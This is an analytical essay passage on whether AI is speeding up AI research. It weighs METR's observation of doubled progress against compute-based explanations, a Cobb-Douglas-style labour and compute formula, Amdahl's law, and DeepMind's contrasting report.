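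According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A year of doubled progress is compatible with the landscape models, although this observation seems to conflict with them. Such a year could occur if total research attempts had been doubling every year and AI then tripled the number of attempts per year once, after which they grew at the old rate.

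| Year after the jump | Growth in total attempts | Progress compared with the old yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.2-fold | 1.1 times |

The calculation assumes that equal steps on the capability index require equal percentage increases in attempts, as they would if performance followed a power law and the index measured its logarithm. Under this assumption, the first year looks the same as the start of a permanent acceleration. If AI keeps increasing the growth rate of attempts, progress can stay fast or speed up, even though each attempt adds less. Several more years of data would help distinguish these cases.

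METR's attribution to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

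(research labour)^0.55 · (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this formula, labour supplies ideas and computing power tests them. Quadrupling labour alone raises progress 2.1-fold, while quadrupling both raises it fourfold. The formula predicts larger gains from faster thinking than Amdahl's law does. With the same computing power, a thousandfold increase in labour raises progress 45-fold, but under Amdahl's law, if experiments took up a fixed 45% of the time in each attempt, the speed-up could never exceed 2.2-fold. The formula assumes that clever researchers can keep getting more out of each experiment, which may hold for small changes but is uncertain for very large ones.

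Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Both findings could be right if the companies differ in how they use AI or in how much computing power they have for experiments. Writing code is also only part of an attempt, so if it took a quarter of the time, making it instant would speed up research by at most a third.

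Neither finding directly tests a landscape model, because neither separates the number of attempts from the improvement each attempt brings. The same doubling could come from more experiments, better-chosen experiments or a new approach that made the remaining improvements easier to find.
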